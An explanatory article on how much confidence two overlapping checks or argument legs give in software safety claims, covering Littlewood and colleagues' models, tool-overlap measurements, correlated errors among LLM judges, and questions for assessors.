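Suppose half of all programs of some kind contain one serious fault, the rest contain none, and two checks each miss 30% of such faults. If fault-free programs always pass, the probability that a program that passes both checks is faulty is m/(1 + m), where m is the chance that both checks miss the fault. If the checks miss faults independently, m is 9% and the probability is 8%. If they always miss the same faults, m is 30% and the probability is 23%. If only one program in 20 contained a fault, rather than half, these probabilities would be 0.5% and 1.6%.

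Littlewood worked on this second question with Robin Bloomfield, a specialist in safety assessment, and David Wright, a colleague at City University. They define confidence as the probability that a particular expert, given the available evidence, assigns to a claim being true. Doubt is one minus confidence. A typical claim is that a reactor's protection system fails on fewer than one in 1,000 demands, which are occasions when it has to act.

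A little doubt can matter more than the failure rate in the claim. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, consider an expert who has doubt x that the failure probability is below y and will say nothing more. In the worst case, the system fails with probability y if the claim is true and on every demand if it is false. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

x + y − xy

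If an expert is 99% confident that the failure rate is no worse than one in 1,000, the chance of failure could still be as high as about 1.1%, eleven times the claimed rate. To support a claim of one in 1,000 by this reasoning, the expert would need 99.91% confidence in a rate of one in 10,000.

### Arguments with two legs

One way to reduce doubt is to support a claim with two different lines of argument, or legs. Each leg combines evidence with assumptions about what the evidence means. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, give the example of the protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. One leg rested on the quality of the development process and the other on direct evaluation of the finished system.

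Another pairing is statistical testing with formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. About 4,600 test demands without a failure can justify 99% confidence that the system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. But the tests have to represent real use, and the test oracle, which decides whether each output is right, has to be correct. Suppose these assumptions are false with probability p, in which case we give the claim no credit. If they are true, the tests leave doubt a. The total doubt is then

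a(1 − p) + p

If *a* and *p* are both 1%, the total doubt is about 2%. More tests can bring *a* close to zero, but the total doubt never falls below *p*.

A second leg can reduce it further if its assumptions are true when the first leg's are false. Bloomfield and Littlewood treat a successful proof as leaving no doubt if the specification correctly describes what the engineers need. The doubt after both legs is then at most

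a × P(only the proof's assumptions are false) + P(both legs' assumptions are false)

In their example, a is 10% and each leg's assumptions are false with probability 10%. Testing alone gives 81% confidence and verification alone gives 90%. They calculate the combined confidence for independent assumptions, and the same formula gives the other rows:

| Chance that both legs' assumptions are false | Confidence from both legs |
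|---|---|
| 0% | 99% |
| 1% (independent) | 98.1% |
| 5% | 94.5% |
| 10% (always false together) | 90% |

In the last row, testing adds nothing to verification. The overlap between false assumptions matters in the same way as the covariance of two checks' difficulty functions. Bloomfield and Littlewood expect false assumptions to be positively correlated, because engineers who misjudge how people will use a system may also have misunderstood what it needs to do.

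### When both legs depend on the specification

These calculations keep the probability of a false assumption fixed, whatever the evidence. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, let the evidence change it. Their claim is again a failure rate below one in 1,000, and they consider a system that has passed every test and the verification. They make these assumptions:

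- The tests match real use perfectly, and a correct oracle notices every failure.
- An incorrect oracle never reports a failure.
- Every program passes verification against an incorrect specification.
- Against a correct specification, verification occasionally passes an imperfect program or rejects a perfect one.
- Low failure rates are more likely if the specification is correct.

Littlewood and Wright admit that the first assumption is unrealistic. They chose the second and third to be pessimistic.

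To see what these assumptions imply, take a program that fails once in 500 demands, which is twice the acceptable rate. The testers run 4,602 tests, and verification against a correct specification passes 4% of imperfect programs. The chance that this program passes both legs is:

| | Oracle correct | Oracle incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Specification correct** | 0.0004% | 4% |
| **Specification incorrect** | 0.01% | 100% |

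If the specification and the oracle are both wrong, a bad program always passes, however many tests the team runs. This is a serious risk because engineers often derive the oracle from the specification, so an error in the specification can carry over to the oracle.

In one of Littlewood and Wright's examples, the specification and the oracle each have an 80% chance of being correct, and there is a 10% chance that both are wrong. If their errors were independent, that chance would be 4%. Verification alone leaves 12% doubt, testing alone leaves 7.4%, and the two together leave 6.2%. Adding verification to testing therefore removes only about a sixth of the doubt that remains after testing.

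Littlewood and Wright's best-known example is more encouraging. Each leg alone leaves 12% doubt, and both together leave 4.5%. But under the probabilities they list, the oracle is correct 71% of the time if the specification is wrong and only 38% of the time if it is right. They describe the association between a correct specification and a correct oracle as positive, but these figures make it negative. With a positive association of the same size and everything else unchanged, the doubt after both legs is 9.1%. With no association, it is 6.9%.

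Even in the published version, the main limit on confidence is the chance that the specification and the oracle are both wrong. That chance starts at 10% and accounts for nearly nine tenths of the doubt that remains after both legs succeed.

### When good news does not help

Littlewood and Wright also searched for cases in which a successful second leg brings little or no benefit. In one, successful verification gives 67.018% confidence, and 19,921 tests without a failure then raise it only to 67.025%. After the verification, nearly all the remaining doubt is about whether the specification and the oracle are both wrong. If they are, even a bad program would pass the tests, so passing them is little evidence that the program is good.

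In another case, adding a second kind of evidence lowers confidence in the claim. An expert starts with 80% confidence. Successful verification alone would raise it to 96.6%, and 10,006 failure-free tests alone would raise it to 99.96%. With both, confidence is only 96.7%, so adding the verification to the tests makes the doubt almost 90 times as large.

The reason is that the expert was almost certain beforehand that the specification was correct, but gave the software only a 1% chance of being perfect. The expert also thought that imperfect software had almost no chance of passing verification against a correct specification. A pass therefore means either that the software is perfect, which seemed unlikely, or that the specification is wrong. The probability of a wrong specification rises from 0.03% to nearly 4%. Since the expert expects a wrong specification to come with a wrong oracle,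 the test results also lose much of their value.

Littlewood and Wright note that some of the numbers look unrealistic, and they do not say that real experts hold such beliefs. Their pessimistic assumption that everything passes against a wrong specification also strengthens the effect. They found no case in which adding successful tests to a successful verification lowered confidence. They prove this can't happen when the claim is that the software never fails, because perfect software passes every test.

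Safety engineers still sometimes combine the legs of an argument by multiplying the doubts left by each. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) accept this only if the legs are independent. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence and static analysis gives 90%, so multiplying the doubts of 5% and 10% leaves a doubt of 0.5%, or 99.5% confidence. They then multiply that confidence by their 90% confidence that the legs are diverse and independent enough, which leaves 89.5%.

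That is lower than the confidence from testing alone, because the calculation adds nothing for the case where the legs are not independent. Bloomfield and Rushby also give a bound that does not assume independence. Two sound legs together give at least as much confidence as the better one, which here is 95%.

Working on the shared assumption itself may be more useful. Bloomfield and Rushby adapt Littlewood and Wright's model to a case with a weak oracle, using invented probabilities. In their example, incorrect software passes its tests 33% of the time. This falls to 13% if the team first has to establish that the specification is easy to test against, which makes a correct oracle more likely.

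### Measured overlaps

Few assessors will have measurements of how much their own checks overlap, but researchers have published some for software tools and LLMs. Algaith, Nunes and colleagues (2018), in *Finding SQL Injection and Cross Site Scripting Vulnerabilities*, compared five static analysis tools on more than 130 plugins for WordPress, a system for building websites. The plugins' code had 647 lines with SQL injection faults, which let an attacker interfere with a site's database, and 6,179 comparable lines without them.

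| Tools and rule | Faulty lines found | Safe lines flagged |
|---|---|---|
| phpSAFE alone | 58.6% | 0.9% |
| phpSAFE or WAP | 77.0% | 0.9% |
| phpSAFE or RIPS | 78.2% | 2.4% |
| phpSAFE, RIPS or WAP | 90.1% | 2.4% |
| Any of the five | 91.3% | 2.4% |
| At least three of the five | 9.4% | 0.2% |

WAP alone found only 24% of the faulty lines, but it found many that phpSAFE missed and raised no false alarms. Together the two tools missed 23% of the faulty lines, whereas they would have missed 31% if their misses had been independent. Using all five tools increased detections by more than half, but raised the share of alarms that were false from about one in eight to one in five.

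The true overlap is probably less favourable. Algaith and colleagues took their list of faults partly from a public database and partly from the tools' own findings, which people then confirmed. Like the set of planted railway faults, this list probably leaves out many faults that every check misses.

*SAFuzz* (Yang, Inani and colleagues, 2026) combined two methods of testing programs that an LLM had written for competition problems. Fuzzing runs a program on many automatically generated inputs, and is good at finding crashes and programs that take too long. The other method used an LLM to write unit tests, which check whether particular inputs give the right outputs. Of 336 faulty programs, fuzzing found 226 (67.3%), unit tests found 163 (48.5%), and the combination found 267 (79.5%). Adding unit tests to fuzzing therefore increased the number of detections by 18.1% and raised the detection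 rate by about 12 percentage points.

If the methods had missed programs independently of each other, there would have been about 279 detections. The methods look for different problems, but they missed the same programs slightly more often than they would have by chance. Half of the prompts were written to encourage faults, so the overlap might be different for ordinary code.

Yang and colleagues do not list false alarms. Their accuracy figures imply about 40 among the 240 correct programs for unit tests alone, but only about 11 for the combination. The combination cannot have fewer if it flags every program that the unit tests flag, so it is unclear how many false alarms came with the extra detections.

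Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured overlap among nine LLMs from seven model families. Each LLM judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer for each of the 1,000 pairs was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, the effective number of independent votes is

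k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 90.9% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been right on about 99.98%. Choosing models from different companies did not ensure different errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.44 for two models from OpenAI.

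Kohli's figure of 2.2 votes applies to majority voting, in which the panel is wrong when most of its members choose the same wrong answer. With software checks, any one check can usually flag a fault, so a fault escapes only if all of them miss it. The same nine LLMs look more useful under that rule. The panel got 280 pairs wrong, including ties that were broken wrongly. A person who reviewed every pair on which the judges disagreed would have seen 251 of those 280, but would have had to review 681 pairs, most of which the panel had judged correctly.

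Kohli also tested whether shared difficulty could explain the correlation. Independent judges would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote, after allowing for difficulty, but the panel reached 72%. Differences in difficulty accounted for only 7% of the shortfall. However, Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about each pair, and some pairs may be easy for people but hard for every LLM. These would count as difficult in Littlewood and colleagues' model, because a difficulty function describes how often the check itself fails. The result therefore doesn't rule out conditional independence in their sense.

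The effective number of votes stayed between 1.9 and 2.5 across three other sets of questions and several changes to the prompts. Newer models have since appeared, and their errors may overlap more or less than those of the models in the panel.

Overlap also matters for methods of making AI systems safe. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compare seven alignment techniques, which aim to prevent AI systems from causing harm, against seven conditions that might make them fail. One condition is that developers are unwilling to accept the cost or loss of performance that safety requires. They tentatively conclude that many of the techniques share failure modes, with notable differences. They suggest that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails in different conditions from the others. Their analysis is conceptual and does not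 measure how often any technique fails.

### Questions for an assessor

Suppose a supplier reports that inspection and testing each find 90% of faults, that a program has been through both, and that it is therefore 99% certain to be free of faults. Even if the two checks do find 99% of faults together, this is not the probability that none remain. If the program had 200 faults at the start, we would expect two to be left. An assessor should ask:

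- **Which faults do the miss rates refer to?** A check may find 90% of planted faults, or of faults that earlier checks had found, and do much worse on the rest. The faults it misses may also cause most of the failures or the most harm.
- **How did the supplier measure the miss rates?** The answer should include the number of faults, the number of separate attempts to find them, and whether the people and the time available were similar to those for this program.
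- **How often do both checks miss the same fault?** Without evidence about this, the two checks could together miss up to 10% of faults instead of 1%.
- **What could make both results misleading at once?** If the inspectors and the testers relied on the same specification, someone needs to have checked it against what the users need. The same goes for the oracle and for assumptions about how people will use the program.
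- **How many false alarms did each check raise, and who dismissed them?** If the developers had to sort through hundreds of alarms, they may have dismissed a real fault by mistake. The check would then have found the fault, but the program would still contain it.
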